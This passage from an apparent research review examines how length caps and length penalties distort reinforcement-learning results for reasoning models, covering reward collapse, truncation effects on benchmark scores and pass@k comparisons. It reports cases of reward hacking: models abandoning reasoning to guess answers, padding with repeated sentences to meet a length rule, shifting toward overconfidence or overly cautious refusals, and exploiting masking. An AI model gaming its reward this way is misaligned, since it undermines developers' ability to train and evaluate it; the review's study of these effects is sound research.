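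They attribute the collapse to the reward, which could explain it without a cap. If the reasoning rarely changes the label, dropping it hardly affects the reward. A cap could have added to the pressure, depending on its size. A typical response of 250 words is roughly 330 tokens, at about four tokens for every three words. A 256-token cap would have cut it off, while a cap of several thousand tokens would hardly have affected any responses. The collapse would look the same with either cap.

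The model's measured rate of factual errors also fell with the shorter responses, but Liu, Lu and colleagues attribute this largely to the model making fewer statements that could be wrong. A cap can have the same effect on any count of errors per response. If 1 statement in 20 is false, cutting a response from 20 statements to 4 lowers the average count from 1 error to 0.2, an 80% fall, even though the model is no more reliable.

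Encouraging longer reasoning only partly fixed the problem. A reward for staying within a target length range raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.54 for one model and left another at 0.49. Adding a rubric-based reward for reasoning quality brought the two models to 0.60 and 0.61. Each score is uncertain by about 0.1, so the gain from each step is not firmly established. Still, the larger total gains suggest that the models needed to reason better, not just at greater length.

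The other collapse fits the idea of cap pressure more closely. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned +3 and anything else −3, plus a format score between −1 and +1. The cap was 3,600 tokens.

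Around step 23,000, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Responses then shrank to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to roughly its previous level. Nine tokens were enough for the format markers and the answer, with no reasoning.

The reward values show how a cap could have caused this. A correctly formatted guess earns +4 if right and −2 if wrong, so blind guessing averages +1. A response cut off before its answer gets −3 or −4, depending on which format markers it contains. If the long responses were hitting the cap, the model could gain 4 or 5 points on average by guessing immediately.

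But other runs with the same cap had different results. When Mule and colleagues first trained the model on a small set of example explanations, it kept reasoning coherently under the same algorithm. When they kept this initial training but switched to Dr. GRPO, the reasoning shrank to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates. The starting model and the loss therefore affected the outcome, and the cap was at most one of several causes.

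Neither the moderation experiment nor this one isolates the cap's effect. That would require repeating the collapsing run with a higher cap and everything else unchanged, and measuring truncation rates in both runs. The higher cap should delay or prevent the collapse if the original cap was responsible, but the reasoning should disappear at about the same point if the reward alone was.

Whether such a collapse counts as reward hacking also depends on what the model is for. On the idea-comparison test, the version trained without example explanations scored 72.7%, and the version that kept its reasoning scored 71.4%. A model trained on labelled examples to give only the answer scored 77.1%. If the goal was accurate predictions, dropping the reasoning did no visible harm. But Mule and colleagues also wanted explanations that people could read and assess, which a 9-token response doesn't provide.

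### When the pressure moves to another trait

Mule and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by penalising responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The model then repeated three or four sentences before giving its answer, which satisfied the length rule but did not restore the missing reasoning. Because they changed two settings at once, it is unclear exactly how much the minimum length contributed, but one would expect a rule that counts characters to encourage repetition.

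*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names the broader pattern, in which correcting one bias in the reward shifts optimisation onto another trait that the reward also favours. For example, a model that can no longer earn reward by writing more might start to sound more certain if the reward model also rewards certainty.

They tested this on a scale that small groups can afford, with each experiment running on a single GPU. They used TRL's version of GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on general chat prompts, with 4 responses per prompt and a cap of 256 tokens. The rewards came from the same Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues had tested, minus a penalty for length:

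reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The twelve runs used penalty strengths (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At λ = 8, a 200-token response loses 16 points, nearly as much as the average score this reward model gave GPT-5's answers in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
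| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also output a probability that the answer was correct. In the last row, 0.5 would mean that these probabilities distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

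The strongest penalty shortened responses and left MMLU accuracy intact, but TriviaQA accuracy fell 15 points and the model became slightly more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their values before training. The runs differed only in the penalty and the random seeds, so the comparison is direct evidence that the penalty caused the change.

The evidence that optimisation shifted to raising stated confidence in particular is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence.

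Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging. Leaving out a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" would reduce the length penalty and could raise the reward model's score, since reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the trained model relied more on confident wording to earn reward. They also did not check whether it refused more questions, which they consider unlikely but which could lower its accuracy too.

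The size of the effect is uncertain too. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at λ = 4 could be due to chance. All twelve runs used the same starting model, reward model and dataset.

A simple model helps to explain why a length penalty can affect other traits at all. Suppose that length, confidence and accuracy vary together across the starting model's responses and follow a joint normal distribution. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, then adding a length penalty has this effect:

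change in a trait = −(penalty per token / strength of drift penalty) × covariance of the trait with length

A length penalty changes traits that correlate with length in the starting model, even if the reward doesn't score them. For example, the penalty raises confidence if the model's longer answers are less confident, and lowers accuracy if they are more accurate.

Lamparth and colleagues use a model of this type to prove that scores on a fixed set of texts can't be used to tell whether a correction has worked. They construct four starting models with different covariances. The correction improves the first without side effects, improves the second but also changes an unwanted trait, shifts the third from one bias to another and makes it worse, and only makes the fourth worse. The reward model gives the fixed texts exactly the same scores in all four cases, so the outcomes can be told apart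 only by examining the responses that the trained models write.

### Why a cap is not the same as a penalty

A cap can similarly discourage long responses. In runs by Yeo and colleagues with the simple reward for correct answers, the share of responses that exceeded the context window rose and then levelled off below 100%. They interpret this as the limit acting like an implicit length penalty, since responses that exceeded it received no reward.

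The same covariances would then affect how traits change. In the extreme case, the penalty for being cut off is so harsh that the model produces only responses that finish, but otherwise behaves as before. The average of each trait then becomes its original average among finished responses. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, average confidence would rise by about 0.40 standard deviations if the cap originally cut off half of the responses, and by about 0.05 if it cut off 5%.

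A cap can redirect optimisation only to the extent that responses reach it, whereas a penalty per token also applies to short responses. At λ = 8, a 100-token answer scores 8 points more than an equally good 200-token answer. Under a cap of 256 tokens with no penalty, both score the same, so training doesn't push the model to remove hedges or explanations from an answer that already fits.

Under a length penalty, the model can drop the words that contribute least to its reward, wherever they occur, whereas a cap removes the end of the response, which may contain the final answer or an important qualification. A capped model may learn to put the answer first. This would keep its reward high, but any reasoning would come after the answer and could no longer affect it.

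The run with λ = 0 is some evidence against a strong effect from the cap alone, because it had the same 256-token cap as the others and its accuracy and confidence barely changed from before training. Its responses averaged 204 tokens, which suggests that many reached the cap if the tests also used it. But if the code scored those responses as ordinary answers, the run could not test whether pressure to finish within the cap redirects optimisation.

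It is hard to predict which trait a length penalty will change. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its answer when a user objected, which is one form of sycophancy, or being too ready to agree with the user. A correlation in other data might have suggested that pressure for brevity would make models more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses in which eight models gave advice to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different kinds of sycophancy, but the correlation in the advice data was a poor guide to the penalty's effect in the GRPO experiment.

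Lamparth and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which another group trained models with a fixed length penalty and a different reward model. The remaining reward hacking took the form of excessively cautious refusals, which a researcher checking only for overconfidence would have missed. However, the group did not measure how often the same models refused without the penalty.

### What "no reward hacking was seen" can mean

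In a capped run, this statement supports only the conclusion that no hack appeared within the permitted length, during the training that took place, in the traits the researchers measured. The reward curve adds little to that. In the run by Mule and colleagues, the reward was about as high after the reasoning disappeared as before, so the final reward alone would not have revealed the change. Average length would have revealed it, but not the lost accuracy in the Llama experiment, where the strongest penalty would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only length and MMLU.

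A report of no reward hacking is less reliable when many responses reach the cap, because a hack may be starting just as generation stops. A model that would begin to repeat itself at token 3,000 looks, under a cap of 2,048, as if it needed more room to reason. Under some forms of masking, a model can also avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by running past the cap. If almost no responses reach the cap, the model is stopping before it has to, so the cap is unlikely to be hiding a hack that the model has already learned. Further training could still produce one, as it did with the repeated text.

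Researchers can also wrongly blame the reward for an effect of the cap. When a model gives bare answers in a run capped at 256 tokens, the same reward might still favour careful work if the model had room to finish it. Without a run at a higher cap, a researcher can report that the model skipped its reasoning under these conditions, but can't tell whether the reward or the cap was responsible.

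## Reasoning gains that come from finishing in time

A model whose responses are initially too long for the cap can raise its reward just by finishing more of them. The training curve then looks like improving reasoning, although the model may only be solving the same problems in fewer tokens. In evaluation, too, the trained model can outscore the original model just by hitting the cap less often.

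### Two ways to raise the reward

He and colleagues, who trained the Skywork models, split the reward into two factors. Take one prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward adds up every response the model might write:

expected reward = sum over all responses of (probability × reward)

A cut-off response has no final answer and gets 0, so only finished responses contribute. Multiplying and dividing by the chance of finishing, P(finish), gives:

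expected reward = P(finish) × [sum over finished responses of (probability × reward) / P(finish)]

The part in square brackets is the accuracy among finished responses, so:

expected reward = P(finish) × accuracy among finished responses

Training can raise the share of responses that finish within the length cap, by making the model write more briefly or stop more reliably, or it can raise the share of finished answers that are right.

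The identity is exact when cut-off responses score zero. If the checking program can find an answer in unfinished text, the reward has a second term, (1 − P(finish)) × accuracy among cut-off responses. This term is large in one of the evaluations below.

Here is an invented example. Before training, 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct. After training, 95% finish but only 60% of those are correct:

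before: 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%

after: 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

The reward rises by 15 points while accuracy among finished responses falls by 10 points. If accuracy had not changed, the higher finishing rate would have raised the reward to 66.5%.

The fall in accuracy among finished responses from 70% to 60% can be explained by more responses to hard problems finishing, without the model becoming less careful as it rushes to beat the cap. Out of 100 responses, 60 finished before training and 42 were correct. After training, 95 finished and 57 were correct. If the first 60 are as accurate as before, the 35 new ones contain 15 correct answers, an accuracy of 43%. Harder problems tend to need longer responses, so the newly finished responses would mostly be to harder problems, and we should expect them to be less accurate.

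A second invented example has just two prompts, with equal numbers of responses to each. Training makes the model finish the hard one more often and changes nothing else:

| | Finish | Correct if finished | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, before | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Hard prompt, before | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Both together, before | 50% | 83% | 41.5% |
| Easy prompt, after | 90% | 90% | 81% |
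| Hard prompt, after | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Both together, after | 90% | 55% | 49.5% |

Accuracy among all finished responses drops from 83% to 55%, although the model's accuracy on each prompt hasn't changed. A reader can't distinguish this from real rushing in a training log that pools all prompts, but could with separate figures for each prompt.

The identity holds for each prompt, and for a pooled batch if the accuracy is pooled too. It fails if each factor is averaged over the prompts before multiplying. Before training, the two prompts have an average finishing rate of 50% and an average accuracy of 55%, which would give a reward of 27.5% instead of the true 41.5%.

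### The first hundred steps of the Skywork run

The first stage of the main Skywork run shows this pattern on real data. At the start, the 8K cap cut off about 40% of responses, so the model could have scored about 60% at most, even if every finished answer had been right.

Overall training accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, even though accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. The truncation rate also fell sharply, and He and colleagues name this as the main source of the early gain. Accuracy among finished responses began to rise slowly only after step 100.

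They don't separate the two explanations for the early fall. The change in the mix of problems must account for some of it, because so many responses that used to hit the cap now finished.

A test with more room is more informative. On AIME 2024 with a limit of 32K tokens, the model from the end of the 8K stage scored about the same as the model it started from. Its average response had shrunk from roughly 12,500 tokens to 5,400. So the first stage more than halved the length of the reasoning and left accuracy at 32K about where it was. (Accuracy at 32K did improve in the later stages, which had higher caps.)

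Halving the length at equal accuracy is a real achievement, and it makes the model better for anyone who has to run it under an 8K limit. But someone who saw only the 8K training curve would probably conclude that the model had become better at mathematical reasoning, which the test at 32K doesn't support.

### How much of a lead can the cap explain?

The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare a trained model with its base, the model that training started from. Suppose they test one model twice, at a low and a high evaluation cap, and cut-off responses score zero. Then:

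gain from the higher cap = share of responses newly finished × accuracy among them

If the base model hits the low cap more often than the trained model does, it usually gains more from a higher cap, which shrinks the trained model's lead. Even if every cut-off base response would have reached a correct answer, the base model's score would rise by no more than its truncation rate, so a lead larger than that rate can't come entirely from the base model running out of tokens.

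Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared a range of publicly available reasoning models with their exact base models. Three of the pairs come from SimpleRL-Zoo, a collection of models that one group trained directly from base models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These three start from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Two more start from the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of them from SimpleRL-Zoo and one from a similar project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five comparisons used 1,000 maths problems and an evaluation cap of 8K tokens:

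| Trained model | Base cut off | Trained model cut off | Lead with one attempt (points) | Lead if all cut-off base responses were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B | 1.9% | 0.8% | 14.5 | At least 12.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 14B | 1.4% | 0.6% | 14.3 | At least 12.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 32B | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14.8 | At least 13.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 1.5B | 78.4% | 2.1% | 26.2 | Could vanish |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 1.5B | 78.4% | 3.2% | 42.1 | Could vanish |

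For the three larger models, the cap explains at most about 2 points of the lead, so they did get better at answering these problems in one attempt.

The two largest leads in the table are the least informative about reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to end 78.4% of its responses, so unless the checker found answers in unfinished text, the model could score at most 21.6%. Much of what it learned in training may have been to stop. That is useful, but a 42-point gain of this kind isn't comparable with a 14-point gain from a base model that almost always finishes. A higher cap might not help the small base model if it gets stuck in endless loops.

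### DeepScaleR at three caps

Yang also tested one pair at several limits, which shows more directly what the cap does. DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on maths from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The 1,000 problems were the same at every limit:

| Evaluation cap | Base cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | DeepScaleR's lead with one attempt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
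| 8K | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 |
| 16K | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 |
| 32K | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 |

The two models are the same in every row, but about 60% of the lead at 8K is gone at 32K. The gap between their truncation rates also narrowed by about 13 points, so answers lost to truncation could explain the smaller lead if most of the newly finished responses were correct.

ProRL, another model trained from the same base, shows a similar effect. The 8K cap cut off only 2.0% of its responses. Yang fitted a curve that predicts the trained model's success rate on a problem from the base model's success rate. For a problem that the base model solves half the time, ProRL's predicted odds of success were about 26 to 1 with the 8K cap and 13 to 1 with the 16K cap.

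The remaining lead of 7.6 points is probably real. Half of the 1,000 problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data, which could have inflated its score, so Yang also tested 1,060 competition problems that DeepScaleR had not trained on. With a 32K limit, DeepScaleR solved 68% in one attempt and its base model solved 60%. That limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's responses, almost exactly the size of the lead, so in the worst case the cap could still explain the lead. But that would require nearly every cut-off response to have reached a correct answer if allowed to finish, and the base model got only 60% right overall.

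At 32K, truncation can also understate the gain from training. On the same new problems, Skywork-OR1-7B, the final model from the multi-stage Skywork training, hit the limit in 7.6% of its responses, compared with 2.8% for its base model, so its measured lead of 3.7 points over the base may be too small. An earlier AceReason model trained from the same base scored 80% to Skywork's 78% and hit the limit in only 0.2% of its responses. A higher limit could reverse that ranking, since the 2-point difference in scores is much smaller than the difference in truncation rates.

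### What many attempts reveal

So far each model had one attempt per problem. Researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Yang gives an example that shows how sensitive this is to rare successes. With p = 0.01, a model solves the problem at least once in 256 attempts with probability 92%. With p = 0.0001, the figure is 2.5%. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n responses, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of them drawn at random include a correct one:

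estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 64 responses are correct, the estimated pass@8 is about 24%. The reported score is the average over all problems.

Pass@k is central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. In an influential 2025 paper, Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models at k = 1, but that the base models did better when both had a few hundred attempts. One interpretation is that training makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find but adds few new ones, while the base model keeps a wider range of solutions that appear over many attempts. Other researchers blame the metric or say that training was too short. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the two models' pass@k curves really cross, and that measurement depends on the length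 cap.

To see how, combine pass@k with the two-factor identity. The probability p for one attempt is P(finish) × accuracy among finished responses. Consider two invented problems:

- The base finishes 70% of its responses to the first problem within 8K tokens, and 60% of those are correct. The cap lowers its success per attempt from 60% to 42%, assuming the cut-off responses would have been equally accurate. With ten attempts it succeeds more than 99% of the time either way.
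- The base solves the second problem in 5% of attempts, always with solutions of about 20,000 tokens. With a 32K limit, it almost certainly succeeds at least once in 128 attempts. With an 8K limit it never does, however many attempts it gets.

The cap affects problems like the first less as k grows. It affects problems like the second only when k is large, and those are the problems on which a base model could overtake the trained model. A low cap can therefore exaggerate the trained model's lead at k = 1 and hide the value of k at which the base model overtakes it.

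DeepScaleR's results fit this well. Yang drew 64 responses per problem from each model at 8K and 32K, and 256 at 16K:

| Evaluation cap | DeepScaleR's lead with the most attempts (points) | Does the base overtake it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | +0.5 (64 attempts) | No |
| 16K | −1.1 (256 attempts) | The curves cross, but chance could explain it |
| 32K | −1.5 (64 attempts) | Yes, with statistical support |

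Yang based the verdicts on a 95% confidence band for the whole difference between the curves at once, built by resampling the problems. Separate error bars at each k can't establish that the curves cross, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses and so rise and fall together. A crossover counts as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some smaller k and entirely below zero at some larger one.

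At 8K, this evaluation shows the trained model doing at least as well at every number of attempts up to 64, but at 32K it supports the opposite conclusion. However, the swing at 64 attempts is only 2 points, or about 20 of the 1,000 problems. The crossing at 16K also did not appear when Yang repeated that test on 500 new problems.

The evidence is firmer on the cleaner benchmark, where the base led DeepScaleR by 2.0 points and ProRL by 2.1 with 128 attempts at 32K. Both crossovers had statistical support. The cap can't have created the base's lead at 128 attempts, because it cut off more of the base's responses than of the trained models'. It might have created the trained models' lead at few attempts, so Yang relabelled increasing shares of the base's failed cut-off responses as correct. DeepScaleR's crossover still had statistical support with up to 83% of them relabelled.

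Cut-offs don't explain the losses in DeepScaleR and ProRL either. These losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, where the trained models had settled on one wrong answer. More than 99% of their responses to these problems ended normally, with an answer in the required format. Neither of the two larger models that Yang tested at 32K, AceReason and Skywork, showed a supported crossover, so the loss isn't universal.

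### When the cap hides a gain

In every case so far except Skywork at 32K, a misleading cap favoured the trained model. Yang found a much stronger example of a cap favouring the base model, in programming. With a limit of 8K tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model with one attempt on 542 problems from two standard sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of 2K, both were significantly worse than the base model at every number of attempts up to 64.

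Truncation could explain this result. The 2K limit cut off 50% of the base model's responses and 61–82% of the trained models' responses. An experimenter whose budget limited responses to 2K tokens would have concluded that training had damaged the models' coding ability. DeepScaleR hit the cap less often than its base model on maths but more often on code, so the truncation rate on one type of task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

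Testing a model in reasoning mode instead of direct-answer mode can also reverse the conclusion about whether training helped. Verma, whose 512-token evaluation earlier made a working model look broken, tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024 before and after reinforcement learning. With plain decoding, the score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, or from 3 problems to 8. With reasoning mode on, it fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Verma attributes most of the apparent gain under plain decoding to how answers were extracted from single responses. Reasoning mode makes responses much longer, so a length limit that is harmless in direct-answer mode can cut off many responses in reasoning mode. Without truncation rates, we can't tell whether a limit contributed to this reversal.

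### The same average length is not the same cap

Some methods train models to reason more briefly, and here finishing in time is the whole point. It is still easy to misjudge how much they achieve. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, trained several small models with two such methods. One of them loosens the drift penalty on tokens that look redundant, and the other changes the reward for individual tokens. To show that training does more than clip the output, they also ran an untrained Qwen3-4B with a hard limit of 2,048 tokens:

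| Qwen3-4B | Evaluation cap | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8,192 | 6,132 | 62.4% |
| Untrained | 2,048 | 2,018 | 31.9% |
| Trained, drift-penalty method | 8,192 | 1,886 | 61.0% |
| Trained, reward method | 8,192 | 2,026 | 62.3% |

The lower limit halved the untrained model's score, from 62.4% to 31.9%, a drop that an unwary reader could mistake for a difference between two models. Scores fell by 20 points on AIME 2025, 33 on MATH-500 and 40 on AMC, a set of somewhat easier competition problems.

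Zeng and colleagues compare the last three rows and attribute a gap of about 30 points to training, at an equal budget of roughly 2,000 tokens. But only the untrained model was capped at 2,048 tokens. The trained models could use up to 8,192, and their responses on AIME averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens, so many would have hit the lower cap. The true gap at 2,048 tokens is probably large but almost certainly below 30 points. When the cap was 8,192 tokens for both trained and untrained versions, training did not improve this model's accuracy. The result is more accurately described as a cut of about two-thirds in response length at almost the same accuracy, which is still a good result.

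The two-factor identity also fails in the hard-limit test, which cut off 93.3% of responses. If those had all scored zero, accuracy could not have exceeded 6.7%, yet it was 31.9%, so the checker must have given credit to many unfinished responses. One full response that Zeng and colleagues print suggests how. The model boxes its answer at the end of its reasoning, then writes the whole solution out again. A cap that fell during the second version would leave the boxed answer intact. A truncation rate can therefore overstate how many answers a cap removes, particularly for models that reason first and write up the solution afterwards.

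A length cap can cut off a correct answer just before the model finishes writing it. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model had to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. It found the right answer, 117, and rechecked it several times, but reached the 8,192-token cap while writing its conclusion. The text stops at "answer is 11", and the checker scored it as a failure. The trained version solved the problem in 1,897 tokens. The reward method raised this model's average score from 61.9% to 68.3%, and some of that gain must come from answers like this one, which the base model had already found but not finished writing.

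Comparisons with much larger models are even harder to interpret. Kimi-K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, scored zero on AIME, and its responses averaged exactly 2,048 tokens, so every one must have hit a 2,048-token limit. It averaged 40.0% over the four benchmarks, against 62.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model with the drift-penalty method. Because the smaller model's token limit was four times as high, the difference is very weak evidence about which model reasons better.

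Giving every model a high limit removes most of this problem, though truncation could still account for small differences in scores. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on text versions of video games, and trained other copies on maths and on code. They tested all of them on 3,100 reasoning puzzles with a limit of 32K output tokens. The base model scored 56.0%, the code-trained model 59.0%, the maths-trained model 62.3% and the game-trained model 63.5%. For truncation alone to explain the 7.4-point gain from games, the cap would have to cut off at least 7.4 percentage points more of the base model's responses than of the game-trained model's. A difference of only 1 or 2 points in truncation rates could produce the game-trained model's 1.2-point lead over the maths-trained model. The 95% confidence interval for that lead, 0.4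 to 2.0 points, accounts only for chance in which puzzles were in the test.

### Evaluations where a higher cap changed little

Raising the evaluation cap matters only if more responses finish and enough of them are correct. In two experiments, one of these conditions failed.

In the first, few responses hit the cap to begin with. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, 2026) examined a claim that some maths problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally solves them but barely improves on them during training. The claim depends on identifying which problems are hard, so they sampled 128 responses to each of 1,023 problems from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and labelled a problem hard if at most 10% of the responses were correct.

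They used a cap of 1,024 tokens, while the original study's code defaulted to 5,120. A low cap could make a problem look hard just because its solutions are long, so they repeated the evaluation at 5,120. The truncation rate fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. To compare the two sets of hard problems, they divided the number of problems in both sets by the number in at least one:

| Comparison | Overlap | 95% confidence interval |
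|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens against 5,120 tokens | 0.898 | 0.864–0.931 |
| Two evaluations with the same cap | 0.877 | 0.840–0.913 |

Changing the cap altered the labels no more than repeating the evaluation with the same cap did. If every evaluation labelled 292 problems hard, as the first did, two evaluations with different caps would agree on about 276 of them, and two with the same cap on about 273. The rule for combining labels from five training runs had a much larger effect. One rule selected 74 problems and another selected 228 from the same candidates.

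The formula for the gain from a higher cap explains why so little changed. At most 6.4% of responses were newly finished, and many of those were probably wrong, since a model this small often fails on problems that make it write at length. The result covers only evaluation, because Chakma and colleagues trained their models with the 1,024-token cap and did not repeat the training at 5,120. Performance on hard problems might have improved faster if the models had trained with the higher cap.

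In the second experiment, the cap did cut off responses, but allowing longer ones didn't help. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with different length penalties and plotted accuracy against average response length. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when responses averaged over 12,000 tokens.

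That decline could have been an artefact of the 32K evaluation limit, because the models with the longest responses would hit it most often. So Nohara and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter models again with a 64K limit. The peak was still there, and the truncation rates were about the same because most responses that ran past 32K tokens also ran past 64K.

They conclude that truncation is not the main reason for the decline. The test rules out a shortage of tokens between 32K and 64K, but not failure to finish in general. A response that is still going at 64K has usually produced no answer, so it lowers the score at either limit. If training without a penalty makes such responses more common, accuracy falls because the first factor of the identity falls, and the cause is the model's behavior rather than the cap.

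Their own explanation is that longer reasoning makes individual answers more scattered. They found that as responses got longer, the model's most common answer to each problem was right more often, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. More of the single responses also disagreed with that answer. If responses without an answer count as disagreeing, responses that never finish would add to this scatter too, so the two explanations may overlap. Separating them would require each model's truncation rate and the accuracy of its finished responses, both of which He and colleagues logged in the Skywork run.

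## Whether results from capped training hold when the cap is raised

Testing a finished model with a higher limit can recover answers that the evaluation cap cut off, but it can't show what the model would have learned under a higher training cap. Finding that out requires another training run with a higher cap, or at least a test at lengths far beyond those used in training. Researchers have run such experiments mostly on maths problems. Scores usually change with the training cap, so a low-cap run gives a poor estimate of the score a method can reach. Most models in these experiments recovered from the effects of a low cap, though, once training continued under a higher one.

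### Starting with a low cap and raising it

Many recipes for reasoning models train in stages and begin with a low cap, because short responses take less compute to generate. Researchers can test whether the low-cap stage does lasting harm by comparing a staged run with one that had the high cap from the start.

He and colleagues compared two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, one capped at 16K tokens throughout and the other at 8K for the first 540 steps and 16K after that. Both levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run reached that level roughly 500 steps after the switch and took about 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps. Its responses lengthened and its accuracy rose as soon as the cap went up, so the 8K cap had limited its score without destroying its ability to use more tokens.

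A score of "about 60%" is still consistent with a permanent loss of 2 or 3 points. Each score averages only 8 attempts per problem. This implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, based on figures in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models from the same family.

AceReason raised the cap from 8K to 16K, 24K and finally 32K tokens, and tested with a 32K limit. During the 8K stage, its 7-billion-parameter model first got worse at AIME 2024 while it learned to compress its reasoning. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover and ended the stage at about 55% accuracy, the same as before training. Within 500 steps of the cap rising to 16K, the average training response grew from about 4,000 tokens to 6,500 and accuracy reached 62%.

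A group with a small budget might have stopped training at any of these points. If it had stopped during the dip, it would have reported that reinforcement learning harms reasoning, and if at the end of the 8K stage, that reinforcement learning makes reasoning shorter but no better. Either report would be accurate for that cap and amount of training but wrong about what the method can achieve.

The higher cap may not explain all of the 7-point jump, because the developers also doubled the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 16 when they left the 8K stage. Still, the sudden growth in response length suggests that the cap mattered. Raising the cap again, to 24K, did little on its own. Accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.3% with the full set of about 49,000 problems, but reached 65.9% with only the 2,200 hardest. A model that can already solve most of its training problems within 16K tokens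 presumably gains little from a 24K cap. No run in the comparison used only the hard problems at 16K, so we can't tell whether they required the longer limit.

Researchers disagree about whether to start training with a low cap. In the AceReason experiments, starting at 16K or 24K tokens gave worse results than starting at 8K. But *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, found that training at the full 64K from the start worked better than raising the cap in stages. Supervised training had already taught the model to write responses of up to 64K tokens, and stages with shorter caps could make it unlearn this.

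| Work | Starting model | Comparison | Result of starting low |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 8K then 16K, against 16K throughout | Same accuracy, less training time |
| *AceReason-Nemotron* | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Start at 8K, against start at 16K or 24K | Better |
| *GLM-4.5* | Already trained on responses of up to 64K | Stages up to 64K, against 64K throughout | Worse |

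The difference may be due to how much response length each model had to lose. The distilled 7B model averaged about 12,500 tokens per AIME response, so a final cap of 16K restored most of its usual length. A model accustomed to 64K has to shorten its responses more in the early stages and relearn more later. This is only a guess, because the projects also differ in their data and training methods.

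*AceReason-Nemotron* mentions another disagreement, with the Light-R1 project, whose developers had reported that an 8K cap initially made larger models worse. The AceReason model also got worse at first, so the two projects may have seen the same dip and differed mainly in how long they continued training.

### When training ends under the low cap

Someone with one GPU may never reach the later stages, so the low cap is also the final one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, measured what this costs. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and their simplest baseline was to train with a low cap and treat cut-off responses as wrong. The original model averaged 15,956 tokens on AIME 2024 in their tests, so the test limit must have been far above all three training caps:

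| Training cap | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.9 | 28.9 | 71.6 | 43.3 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
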